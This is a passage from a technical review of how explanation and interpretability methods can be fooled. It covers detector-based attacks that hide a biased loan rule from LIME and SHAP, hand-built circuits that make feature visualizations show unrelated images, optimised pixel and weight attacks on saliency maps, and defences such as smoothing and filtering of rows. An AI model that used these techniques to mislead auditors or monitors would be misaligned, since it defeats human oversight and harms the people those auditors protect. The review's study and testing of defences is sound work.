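The attack is meant to leave decisions on real data unchanged. In 2020, the models built to mislead LIME made the same decision as the biased rule on every test case. The models built to mislead SHAP agreed with it in only 91% of cases on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime, because the detector misclassified some real rows as artificial and sent them to the harmless rule. The attack's perfect score for SHAP on Communities and Crime therefore came from a model that departed from the biased rule in a quarter of its decisions.

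*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) repeated the attack on the same three datasets and got higher agreement for SHAP, between 83% and 99%. The loss of agreement therefore depends on the setup, and no one can rely on it for protection.

### Why SHAP resisted more than LIME

This is partly because the detector works less well on SHAP's rows. Carmichael and Scheirer measured its accuracy in 2022, averaging the rates for real and artificial rows so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy reached 99% for LIME but only 71% to 85% for SHAP.

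In 2020, Slack and colleagues varied the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses artificial rows or raises false alarms. LIME kept ranking race as the most important feature until the F1 score approached 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but worsened gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely.

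Unlike LIME, SHAP also requires its attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the real person and its average output for the background rows. The model applies the biased rule to the real person's row, so some of that rule's effect has to appear somewhere in the explanation.

The Shapley formula shows where it goes. Suppose that the detector catches every artificial row. Then $v(S)$ comes from the harmless rule for every incomplete set of features, and the biased rule matters only when the last feature joins and completes the real row. Each of the $d$ features is last in $1/d$ of the possible orders, so

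$$\phi_i = \phi_i^{\psi} + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{d},$$

where $\phi_i^{\psi}$ is the attribution that feature $i$ would get if the harmless rule were the whole model.

Suppose a person has ten features, the biased rule returns 1 for them, the harmless rule returns 0, and the average output for the background is 0.5. With one decoy, the harmless rule alone would give it −0.5. The extra term adds 0.1 to every feature, so the decoy ends up with −0.4 and each of the other nine features, including race, with 0.1. These sum to 0.5, as they must. Race gets the same small credit as the eight features that neither rule uses.

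With two decoys, the harmless rule's −0.5 splits into −0.25 each, and the extra term changes both to −0.15 in the final explanation. Race still gets 0.1, so it is almost level with the decoys in magnitude. A real detector lets some artificial rows through to the biased rule, which raises race's score and can easily put it back in first place. This fits the lower success rates for two decoys in the table, and Slack and colleagues gave essentially the same explanation in words.

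Changing the explanation method's settings didn't help the auditor much. In 2020 Slack and colleagues found that the attack on LIME worked equally well when they changed how LIME measures distance or how quickly it discounts distant samples. The attack on SHAP worked equally well with 5 or 15 background rows instead of 10, and a background of zeros made it stronger. But models built to mislead LIME didn't work against SHAP, and models built to mislead SHAP had mixed results against LIME. A detector learns to recognise one kind of artificial row, so an auditor has a better chance using a method the developer didn't prepare for than changing the settings of the same one.

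### Sampling closer to the data

The obvious defence is to query the model only about people who could exist. Sarpong and Commey recommend this in their 2026 survey, and Baniecki and Biecek listed several ways to do it in 2023. One version of SHAP fills in missing features from people similar to the applicant instead of from the whole dataset. A version of LIME lets the user rule out impossible combinations of features in advance. Other researchers trained generators to produce realistic rows, or filled in missing features with "knockoffs", synthetic values designed to correlate with the other features as the originals do.

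All of these made the attack less effective in their developers' experiments. Carmichael and Scheirer pointed out weaknesses in two of them in 2022. The version of LIME with constraints needs an expert to write the rules by hand and works only with discrete data. It was unclear whether the version of SHAP that uses similar people gave explanations as good as those of ordinary SHAP, or kept SHAP's mathematical properties.

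Their own defence keeps LIME and SHAP as they are and removes suspicious rows. The auditor collects a set of real rows and records the model's decision for each. For any new row, the auditor then finds its nearest neighbours among the real ones and computes

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. If approved neighbours are at a distance of 1 and rejected ones at a distance of 3, an approval scores 0.75 and a rejection 0.25. A low score means that the model has treated the row unlike the real people closest to it, as one would expect if the harmless rule had taken over. The defence discards artificial rows with low scores and generates new ones until there are enough.

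This defence worked well in the 2022 tests. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how closely each explanation's ranking matched the features the model actually used. For LIME on COMPAS, the match was 0.31 without tampering, 0.10 with it, and 0.31 again with the defence. The scoring got only slightly worse when the auditor had just a tenth of the data.

Proving that a model has been tampered with is harder. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the scores of artificial rows with those of real rows and flagged a model if the gap was large. For SHAP, the gap was at most 0.00 for untampered models and at least 0.12 for tampered ones, so a wide range of thresholds would separate them. For LIME, the largest gap for an untampered model was 0.11 and the smallest for a tampered one was 0.12. A threshold of 0.10 would have flagged an untampered model, and one of 0.13 would have missed a tampered one. The researchers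 also knew which models had been tampered with when they found the workable range, whereas a real auditor would have to choose a threshold without knowing.

The defence also needs real rows that the developer didn't select. In the tests, the auditor used a held-out part of the same dataset, but a lender may be the only party that has such data. The score also depends on clashes with neighbouring decisions, so a harmless rule that usually agreed with the biased one would be harder to detect.

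### What an explanation loses by staying on the data

Even perfectly realistic rows wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a town has two districts of equal size, one for each of two ethnic groups. A loan model approves everyone in the first district and nobody in the second, and doesn't use ethnicity. Ordinary SHAP fills in missing features independently of the ones it keeps, so some of the rows it tests pair one district with the other district's ethnic group. Changing only the ethnicity doesn't affect the output, and for an approved applicant SHAP correctly gives 0.5 to district and 0 to ethnicity.

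If SHAP may use only realistic rows, it must fill in the district that matches the ethnicity, or the ethnicity that matches the district. Either feature then determines the output, so the two share the credit, 0.25 each. A model that used ethnicity alone would get exactly the same explanation, because the two models give the same output for every person who exists, and any method that tests them only on such people cannot distinguish them.

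The lender could no longer fool this version of SHAP by switching to a harmless rule for artificial rows. But an auditor would be unable to tell whether the lender uses ethnicity or a close substitute. Features that always go together in real life can only be separated by querying the model on artificial rows, and the attack exploits those same queries.

People who read explanations may not favour the safer version either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of filling in missing features, and the analysts in the study rated the one that draws each missing feature separately as the clearest. That method ignores all correlations, so it produces even more impossible rows than ordinary SHAP does.

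In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that does not change the sampling. They first replicated the attack on COMPAS, with nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that each method would make up for the other's weakness. The combined score resisted the attack until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

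That is a modest gain, and the test was easy because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built against either LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector built against the combination. Multiplying the scores also creates problems. If an attack on LIME alone reduces race's LIME score to zero, the product is zero however high its SHAP score is. And two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so the result no longer shows whether a feature counted for or against the person.

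### The fooling circuit

Feature visualization is even more vulnerable, because its images look nothing like photographs. It usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase one unit's activation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of network in which the resulting image is unrelated to the photographs that activate the unit.

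Their first construction, the fooling circuit, has six units. Two of them, $D$ and $F$, already exist in the network and respond to donuts and feathers. A third, $E$, is a small classifier that looks at the input image and returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization at any stage of its synthesis. Units $B$ and $C$ act as gates, and $A$ adds up their outputs:

$$A = \underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE)}_{B} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)}_{C}$$

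The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the donut term is far below zero, the ReLU removes it, and $A$ equals $F$. For a visualization, $E$ is 0, so the feather term disappears and $A$ equals $D$. Someone who looks at how $A$ responds to photographs would conclude that it detects feathers, but the visualization procedure receives gradients only from the donut unit, so it draws a donut.

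Ordinary training had already produced the donut and feather units, and Geirhos and colleagues set the connections by hand. They trained only the classifier, which was 99.49% accurate on images it had not seen. In 2024 they added a circuit of this kind to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image-recognition model, and each unit then produced the visualization of another unit. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

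The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss comes from photographs that the classifier mistakes for visualizations. Even on 5,878 pictures of things outside the network's 1,000 classes, the tampered network made the same prediction as the original 98.62% of the time.

The circuit leaves traces. The donut and feather units keep their original visualizations, and anyone who reads the architecture will find an extra classifier attached to the input.

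### Silent units

The other construction needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues left the unit's original output $y$ alone and added a second term to it:

$$\bar y = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar w \ast x + b)$$

Here $\bar w \ast x$ is the response of an extra filter to the image $x$, and $b$ is a negative bias. Suppose photographs produce a response of at most 10 and a visualization produces 60. With a bias of −12, the extra term is 48 for the visualization and zero for every photograph, so it has no effect in normal use. Once the visualization procedure pushes the activation high enough, the extra filter determines what the image looks like.

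Geirhos and colleagues set both the filter and the bias by hand, after measuring how strongly photographs activate the filter. In 2024 they applied this to a layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and all 512 units in the layer produced nearly identical visualizations. The network's accuracy didn't change, and its predictions stayed the same on all 15,878 further photographs from two other collections.

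Unlike the edit to the logits, this edit has not been proven to preserve the outputs for every image. A photograph that activated the filter more strongly than all the tested ones could switch on the extra term. In networks trained to resist malicious changes to their inputs, photographs and visualizations activate the units to a more similar degree, which leaves a smaller margin. In such a network, Geirhos and colleagues (2024) had to accept a small drop in accuracy, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

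People use the method to learn what a unit detects in ordinary images, and they can't necessarily learn that from the pattern that activates it most strongly. These visualizations fail at that purpose, though one could argue they are correct because the planted pattern does activate the altered unit more strongly than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also prove theorems about how little one can infer about a function's other values from its maximum.

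### Does it matter if nobody tampers?

Few developers have reason to plant an image of a donut in a feather detector. Geirhos and colleagues accepted much of this objection in 2024, writing that the scenario may rarely be plausible and that most people develop models with good intentions. They also admitted that a known manipulation is easy to detect, but expected attackers to respond with new ones.

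They answer that a method's reliability shouldn't depend on the developer's honesty. This is convincing when an outsider inspects someone else's model, a use other researchers have proposed for feature visualization. It is much less convincing for a researcher who trained the network herself and wants to understand it. She mainly needs to know whether visualizations are misleading in a network that nobody has altered.

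In the fooling circuit, photographs and visualizations reach the same unit by different routes. Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in an unaltered Inception-V1. They chose the last layer because each unit there corresponds to a known class, such as cats. If a visualization of the cat unit shows the features that activate it in cat photographs, the visualization should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

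For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images, and put the result on a scale:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{other}}}$$

The three correlations compare photographs of a class with its visualizations ($r_{\text{vis}}$), with photographs of other classes ($r_{\text{other}}$) and with other photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$). For example, if these are 0.32, 0.30 and 0.50, $s = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1$. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

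In the 2024 test, the score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

A reviewer suggested that visualizations might score badly only because they differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from outside the original dataset, including pictures of objects the network had no class for. Two photographs of the same object still activated similar units in most layers, far more so than a visualization and a photograph of the same class did. An ordinary change of dataset alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though a visualization may be much further from the training data than any of these photographs.

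The result is a good reason for caution, but it covers only one network, one visualization method and ten randomly chosen classes. The scale also gives higher scores to visualizations that resemble a typical photograph. Cow photographs are similar to each other partly because they tend to include grass, so a visualization that showed only a cow would score lower. Geirhos and colleagues also note that if a unit actually detects grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the cow is irrelevant.

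Visualizations of unaltered networks are still somewhat useful. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which people used them to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. People did better than chance with the visualizations, but better still with photographs that strongly activated the unit. In a one-page summary of their work, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, which fits this evidence well.

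### Visualizations that imitate photographs

Some newer methods try to keep the synthesised image closer to real ones. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how the activations in several layers are distributed for a set of real reference images. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. This discourages the repeated patterns of older visualizations, because a repeated pattern produces many more high activations than a photograph would.

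The images are much easier to recognise. ResNet-50 assigned 99.90% of them to the intended class, compared with 21.30% for the standard method. A model that wasn't used to make the images recognised 66.62% of them, close to its 69.11% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also described them more accurately.

Görgün and colleagues report these results for ordinary networks, not tampered ones. Their method should resist both constructions by Geirhos and colleagues, because its target comes from real images, and the altered units respond normally to those. It would probably also do well on the similarity check, but a good score would be less informative because the method is designed to match the activations of real images, which is close to what the check measures.

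Staying close to the data also has a drawback here. For a unit inside the network, the procedure picks reference images that activate the unit and weights the activations by their relevance to it, so the result depends on the unit. For a class such as "feather", the basic version uses photographs of feathers and matches activations in layers below the output. It doesn't use the output unit's weights, so replacing them with random numbers would still give the same convincing picture of a feather.

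## Attacks found by optimisation, and what they add

Someone who derives a shift or builds a fooling circuit by hand has to know in advance which weakness of the method to exploit. With an automatic attack, they only have to specify a goal, and an optimiser can search for a way to reach it by changing the pixels of one image or the weights of the whole model.

### Searching over the pixels

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou gave an early example in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, a 2017 workshop paper. They searched for small pixel changes that kept the predicted class the same. One version of the search lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally mattered most, and another moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible. For comparison, they made random changes of the same size.

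In a 2017 test on 512 ImageNet photographs, random changes to the images reordered the pixel scores considerably, but the maps kept their overall shape. Changes found by optimisation moved the whole highlighted area. Integrated gradients was more robust than the plain gradient and DeepLIFT, but optimised changes could make its maps meaningless too.

Comparing random changes with those found by optimisation was most revealing for influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a prediction. In the 2017 tests on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, random changes rarely affected which training images ranked as most influential. A change found by optimisation could almost reverse the ranking, and in one example the old and new scores had a rank correlation of −0.98. A tester who had tried only random changes would have concluded that influence functions were stable.

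Keeping only the class fixed is a weak condition, though. The network labelled both images in one pair "hay", but with 66.2% confidence for one and 99.6% for the other. Part of the difference between their maps may therefore reflect a real difference in the output.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) set a stricter condition and a more ambitious goal. Their search minimised the distance between the image's saliency map and a target map chosen in advance, plus a penalty for any change in the network's outputs. They attacked 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. One picture of a dog was given the saliency map of a cat, and another image's map spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

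The six methods included PatternAttribution, which had resisted the attack with the hand-drawn cat, and Guided Backprop, whose map had hardly changed for the altered panda in 2018. The search that produced the panda was for a different class, not a different map.

### Why a small step can move all the credit

Dombrowski and colleagues traced these failures to the shape of the network's function. Images that the network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score.

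For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The output is 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Changing each input by only 0.01 moves all the credit from one feature to the other.

Their defence rounds off such corners. When computing the explanation, but not the prediction, they replaced each ReLU with the softplus function,

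$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big),$$

which is smoother for smaller values of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the gradients in the example become $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ and $(0.4975, 0.5025)$, so the step hardly matters any more. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, if $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, two inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same score satisfy

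$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le \beta\, C\, d(p, q).$$

Here $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. Two images that look alike can be far apart along a strongly curved surface, so the guarantee may be weak in the cases that matter.

Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. For a one-layer network, softplus smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and suitable noise. For deeper networks, the only evidence is that the maps look similar. In the 2019 experiments, both defences recovered the original maps from manipulated images. They also made the attack much harder for someone who knew about the smoothing and aimed the search at the smoothed maps. Softplus needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

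Smoothing makes explanations more stable by making them less exact. At $(1.01, 1)$ the real model responds only to $x_1$, but the smoothed explanation divides the credit almost equally between the two inputs. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), which compared attribution methods on image classifiers. SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last for fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing groups of pixels and checking whether the output fell in proportion to the pixels' scores. Like the occlusion test, this measure relies on off-data inputs, which is a weakness, but the result is consistent with the algebra.

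### Smoothing does not stop the algebraic edits

The bound compares two inputs to the same network, so it doesn't apply to the edit to the logits, which changes the network but not the input. A simple case shows that smoothing doesn't help here.

In the two-class example, adding $5x_2$ to both logits gave the class 1 logit the gradient $(1, 5)$, although $x_2$ has no effect on the probability. That gradient is the same at every input, so averaging gradients with SmoothGrad still returns $(1, 5)$. Replacing ReLUs with softplus doesn't help either, because the example contains no ReLUs.

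If someone adds $g(x)$ to every logit, SmoothGrad removes the added gradient $\nabla g$ only if that gradient averages to about zero over the noisy copies. It would remove a fine ripple such as $0.01 \sin(500x_2)$, whose gradient swings between −5 and 5. But the attacker can choose a linear $g$, whose gradient is the same in every copy. The edit by Lerma and Lucas adds activations from a corner of the image, which aren't a linear function of the pixels, so smoothing might change their heatmap somewhat, but nothing in the theory suggests that the highlight would return to the soccer ball.

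Adding a constant to the input can also change an explanation after smoothing, as the 2017 experiments with SmoothGrad showed. The two networks' smoothed gradients are equal, but gradient times input multiplies them by inputs that differ by that constant.

Conversely, defences against the algebraic edits don't deal with curvature, so an explanation method can pass tests based on those edits and still fail tests based on curvature. For example, explaining probabilities instead of logits defeats the softmax shift. But if the first logit is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the second is 0, the gradient of the class 1 probability still jumps from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between the two neighbouring points.

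### Searching over the weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the model instead of the image, so that its explanations would mislead on images the attacker had never seen. They took trained ImageNet classifiers and continued training them with the objective

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{map}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification error and the second penalises heatmaps that differ from what the attacker wants. In one version, the attacker wanted every heatmap to highlight the frame of the picture. The table gives the share of 10,000 new images on which this worked in 2019, by a threshold that Heo and colleagues set themselves. They computed all the heatmaps at a late layer of the network.

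| Network | Trained to mislead | Grad-CAM misled | LRP misled | Gradient misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

The attacks transfer very unevenly from one explanation method to another, although Heo and colleagues emphasise that they do transfer. Networks trained to mislead LRP often misled the gradient too, whereas networks trained to mislead Grad-CAM almost never misled LRP. In many of these cases, an auditor who compared several methods would have noticed that they disagreed.

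Heo and colleagues reported in 2019 that their attack lowered top-1 accuracy by around 2 points, though the largest loss was 3.1 points, from 76.1% to 73.0% on ResNet50. These losses are small, but the logit edit causes none. The attack's objective also doesn't require the altered network to match the original's answer on any particular image, so the network might now rely on different pixels.

They checked this for one altered network, a DenseNet121 trained to make Grad-CAM's heatmaps misleading. They destroyed pixels in the order of importance given by each heatmap and measured how quickly the altered network's predictions got worse. The original network's heatmap still identified the pixels the altered network relied on, but the altered network's own heatmap did worse than a random order. This is good evidence that, at least in this network, the explanation had become wrong while the model's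 reasoning stayed much the same.

The evidence is weaker for loan and income models. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned small neural networks to hide their use of a sensitive feature. The fine-tuning added a penalty on the gradient of the training error with respect to that feature, which favoured models whose error barely changed with small changes in, say, gender.

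The penalty targeted one gradient, but the feature's importance fell under all six explanation methods tested. On the standard Adult income data, SHAP scores placed gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people on average before fine-tuning, and for practically nobody afterwards. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29.

A model can depend heavily on a feature even when its gradient with respect to that feature is zero. If gender is coded as 0 or 1 and the output rises as $3x^2 - 2x^3$, the slope is zero for both men and women, but the output differs by 1. This explains how the attack can make the gradient misleading. Integrated gradients with a baseline at 0 would still correctly attribute the full difference of 1 to gender. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP also gave the sensitive feature much lower importance, so the models may depend on it less after the attack.

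That is possible, because between 7% and 19% of test predictions changed in the 2020 experiments, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The altered models were still more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they hadn't simply stopped using it. On standard fairness measures, some became fairer and others less fair. Dimanov and colleagues are right that a low importance score doesn't prove a model is fair, but their experiment doesn't fully distinguish a false explanation from a changed model.

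### Shuffled and searched attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, attacked attention-based explanations both manually and automatically. Many language models compute an attention weight for each word, and the weights add up to 1. The models they studied made predictions from an average of the words' vectors, weighted by attention. People often read the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

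The manual attack, from 2019, was to shuffle the weights among the words, keep everything else fixed and measure how much the output changed. The typical change was small on many of the datasets, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. One exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words are strong signs of diabetes.

The automatic attack searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but hardly changed the output. It found very different weights for many texts. For instance, in a review that the model judged negative, an attacker could move the weight from a telling word to an irrelevant one and get the same verdict.

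Suppose the score is linear in the averaged vector, and three words would give scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 if each had all the weight. Any set of weights then gives a score between 1.9 and 2.1. Scores this close can easily occur in the recurrent networks Jain and Wallace used, because each word's vector contains information about its neighbours.

Search can also find alternatives that shuffling mostly misses. Suppose four words would give scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 on their own, and the weights are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the overall score is 3. Half of all shuffles put the weight of 0.9 on a word that contributes nothing, and the score drops to 0.3 or less. A tester who only shuffled the weights might conclude that they matter a great deal, but a search would quickly find that the first two words can swap weights without changing the score. Shuffling does show how a typical change affects the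 output, which a search for the most extreme case can't do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights for a single text may produce weights that no trained model would. They argued that a fair rival explanation should come from a complete model. They therefore trained models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, and succeeded on some datasets.

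They then gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the rival ones did, which suggests the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked nearly as well as learned ones. Attention does little on those tasks, so they are a poor test of whether it explains anything.

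The reply is convincing on its main point, that the existence of a second set of attention weights doesn't prove that the first set misleads. But Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction doesn't determine the attention weights, which is a problem for anyone who presents the original weights as the only possible explanation of the output.

### Drawing a chosen image without an extra circuit

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues misled feature visualization by changing only a network's existing weights, without adding a fooling circuit that an inspector could find (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2025).

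They first worked out what a unit's activation should look like along the route from the starting noise to a target image $q_t$:

$$f(q) = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \|q_t - q\|^2 + C$$

The gradient of this function is $\gamma (q_t - q)$, which always points towards the target. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \eta\gamma$. If $\eta\gamma = 0.1$, only about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Fine-tuning then fits the weights to this function at points along the route, while a second term in the objective keeps the activations on real images close to their original values.

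The attack combines a hand-derived target function with an automatic search for weights that fit it. The proof that the visualization reaches the target image holds only for the exact function and plain gradient ascent, and real networks only approximate that function. In ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues tried to make the visualization of the "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The result had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the picture's composition. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Giving the manipulation much more weight eventually lowered accuracy to 21.97% and made the target image less recognisable.

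Larger models were easier to manipulate. Among 16 versions of a small image classifier, the widest lost 2 to 5 points of accuracy, while the narrowest lost 30 to 51. Bareeva and colleagues also attacked a weapon detector built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. Someone had supposedly trained the detector to let assault rifles through, and after the attack the rifle feature produced a picture of a penguin. The detector still recognised 98.04% of other weapons, down from 99.30%.

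An auditor can catch this by looking at the real photographs that activate the unit most. For the rifle feature, these photographs stayed largely the same and included no penguins in the top 100. This check works because the attack's objective preserves the response to real images.

### A one-step attack without access to the weights

All the searches over pixels or weights described so far need access to the model's internals. The attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and explanations, plus a collection of other images.

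Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a dog and ranks "cat" second. The attacker picks the cat picture that the model classifies with the highest confidence and computes its explanation. They then faintly blend the parts of the cat picture with the highest explanation scores into the dog picture. With a blending weight of 0.06, a pixel value of 100 in the dog picture and 200 in the cat picture becomes 106.

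Pesce and colleagues state their goal as an optimisation problem, but their recipe has no step for trying a change and measuring its effect on the explanation. By the definition used here, it is therefore closer to a manual attack than to an automatic one. Unlike the algebraic edits, it comes with no proof that the prediction will stay the same, and it is based on an educated guess about what disrupts explanations rather than on a term in a method's formula. An attacker who tried many blending weights and kept the best result would be running a small search.

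The attack works better on some models than on others. Pesce and colleagues compared it with random noise, measuring the total change in the scores as a percentage of the original explanation. This can exceed 100% because a map that moves to entirely different pixels loses its old scores and gains new ones. They tested a version of SHAP for neural networks, with a blending weight of 0.06 and a fifth of the positive features. On ViT-B16, a transformer-based image classifier, the attack changed the explanation by 129.3%, compared with 68.7% for noise. On ResNet-18 the gap was much smaller, with 66.9% for the attack and 58.1% for noise. When the attack used only the top 1% of features on ResNet-18, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did, by 21.8% compared with 17.8%.

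The attack also disturbs the prediction more than noise of the same weight does. On ResNet-18, stronger noise on a tenth of the features changed the explanation by 73.6% and the model's confidence by 2.7 points on average. The attack changed the explanation by only 66.9%, while changing the confidence by 3.2 points. This comparison isn't decisive, because stronger noise may be easier to see, but much of the attack's effect on ResNet-18 seems to come from the explanations' general sensitivity rather than from the choice of pixels.

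### What a search can and cannot settle

Automatic attacks have found failures that nobody had derived. Nobody could have predicted from the algebra of the shift experiments that PatternAttribution would reproduce an arbitrary target map. Training DenseNet121 to mislead Grad-CAM also misled the gradient on 92.1% of images, while the same attack on the other two networks did not affect the gradient, and nobody has derived why. Heo and colleagues leave such differences for further research.

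When a search finds nothing, the explanation method may be sound or the search may be weak. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region where the network is linear, so a search that follows the slope of the gradient has no direction to move in. In the example with the larger of two numbers, the search would stay at $(1.01, 1)$ and miss that the credit flips about 0.01 away. Ghorbani and colleagues in 2017 and Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019 solved this by running the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then testing the result on the original. Without this step, a tester could have wrongly concluded that the gradient was robust.

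The same doubt applies to SmoothGrad. In 2019 Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) before SmoothGrad's heatmaps looked convincingly wrong. They concluded that methods averaging over many points are much harder to fool. But their objective penalised the plain gradient's heatmaps, not SmoothGrad's, so a search aimed directly at SmoothGrad might lose less accuracy.

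A successful search is also ambiguous, because the instability may come from the network rather than the explanation method, as it does in the two-number example. Kiourti and colleagues raise this objection to the usual robustness scores and show that the scores can rank explanation methods differently for a well-trained and a badly trained network. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients ranked last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one.

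They propose comparing explanations only between images that the network itself treats as similar, meaning nearby images whose logits for the predicted class differ by no more than a set amount. Their score ranked the methods in the same order for good and bad networks. However, they allowed the logits to differ by up to 5, which can multiply the odds of a class by almost 150. Even with a tighter limit, the score would still penalise the gradient for reporting a real change in the model between the points $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, which are close together and have exactly the same output.

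## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

Kiourti and colleagues could only compare the explanations of similar images with each other, because nobody knew what the networks' outputs depended on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known cause. For example, they can add a watermark to every picture of one class, train a network on the pictures, confirm that it uses the watermark, and check whether the explanation highlights it.

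In these tests, a person chooses what a model's predictions will depend on, uses ordinary training to build in that dependence, and then runs the explanation method as usual, without attacking it. The tests therefore show whether the method can do what people want it for, such as revealing that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's label instead of the bones.

If a method misses a planted cause, that is strong evidence against using it to find causes of that kind, because the model certainly relied on the planted one. Finding a planted cause is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because planted causes tend to be simple and strong, and the researcher knows where to look. A method that finds every planted watermark may still miss a slight tint from one hospital's scanner, and more watermark tests would not show how often it misses causes that nobody planted.

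The confirmation step also needs care, because a network that can classify pictures by the watermark might not do so when the rest of the picture is available. If it uses both the watermark and the bones, an explanation that highlights some bone isn't wrong.

### A watermark that the network has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, designed a dataset in which a network can't succeed without the planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They added a watermark to every picture whose new label was positive. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so any network that does clearly better must be using the watermark.

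With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, so the birds carry no information about them. Each test set had 200 pictures, and the chance of getting 95% of them right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way. Besides watermarks, they used blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random pixels. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured how much of the attribution fell inside the planted region $R$:

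$$\mathrm{Attr}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

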